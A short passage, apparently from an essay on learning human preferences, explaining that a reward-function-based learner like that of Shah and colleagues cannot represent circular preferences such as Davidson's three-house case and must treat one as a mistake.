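Shah and colleagues' learner assumes less than either, since it allows for almost any way of planning. But it still represents what a person wants as a reward function, which gives each outcome a single number and so always ranks outcomes consistently. No reward function can represent the circular preferences of Davidson's man with the three houses, so such a learner has to treat at least one of those preferences as a mistake.
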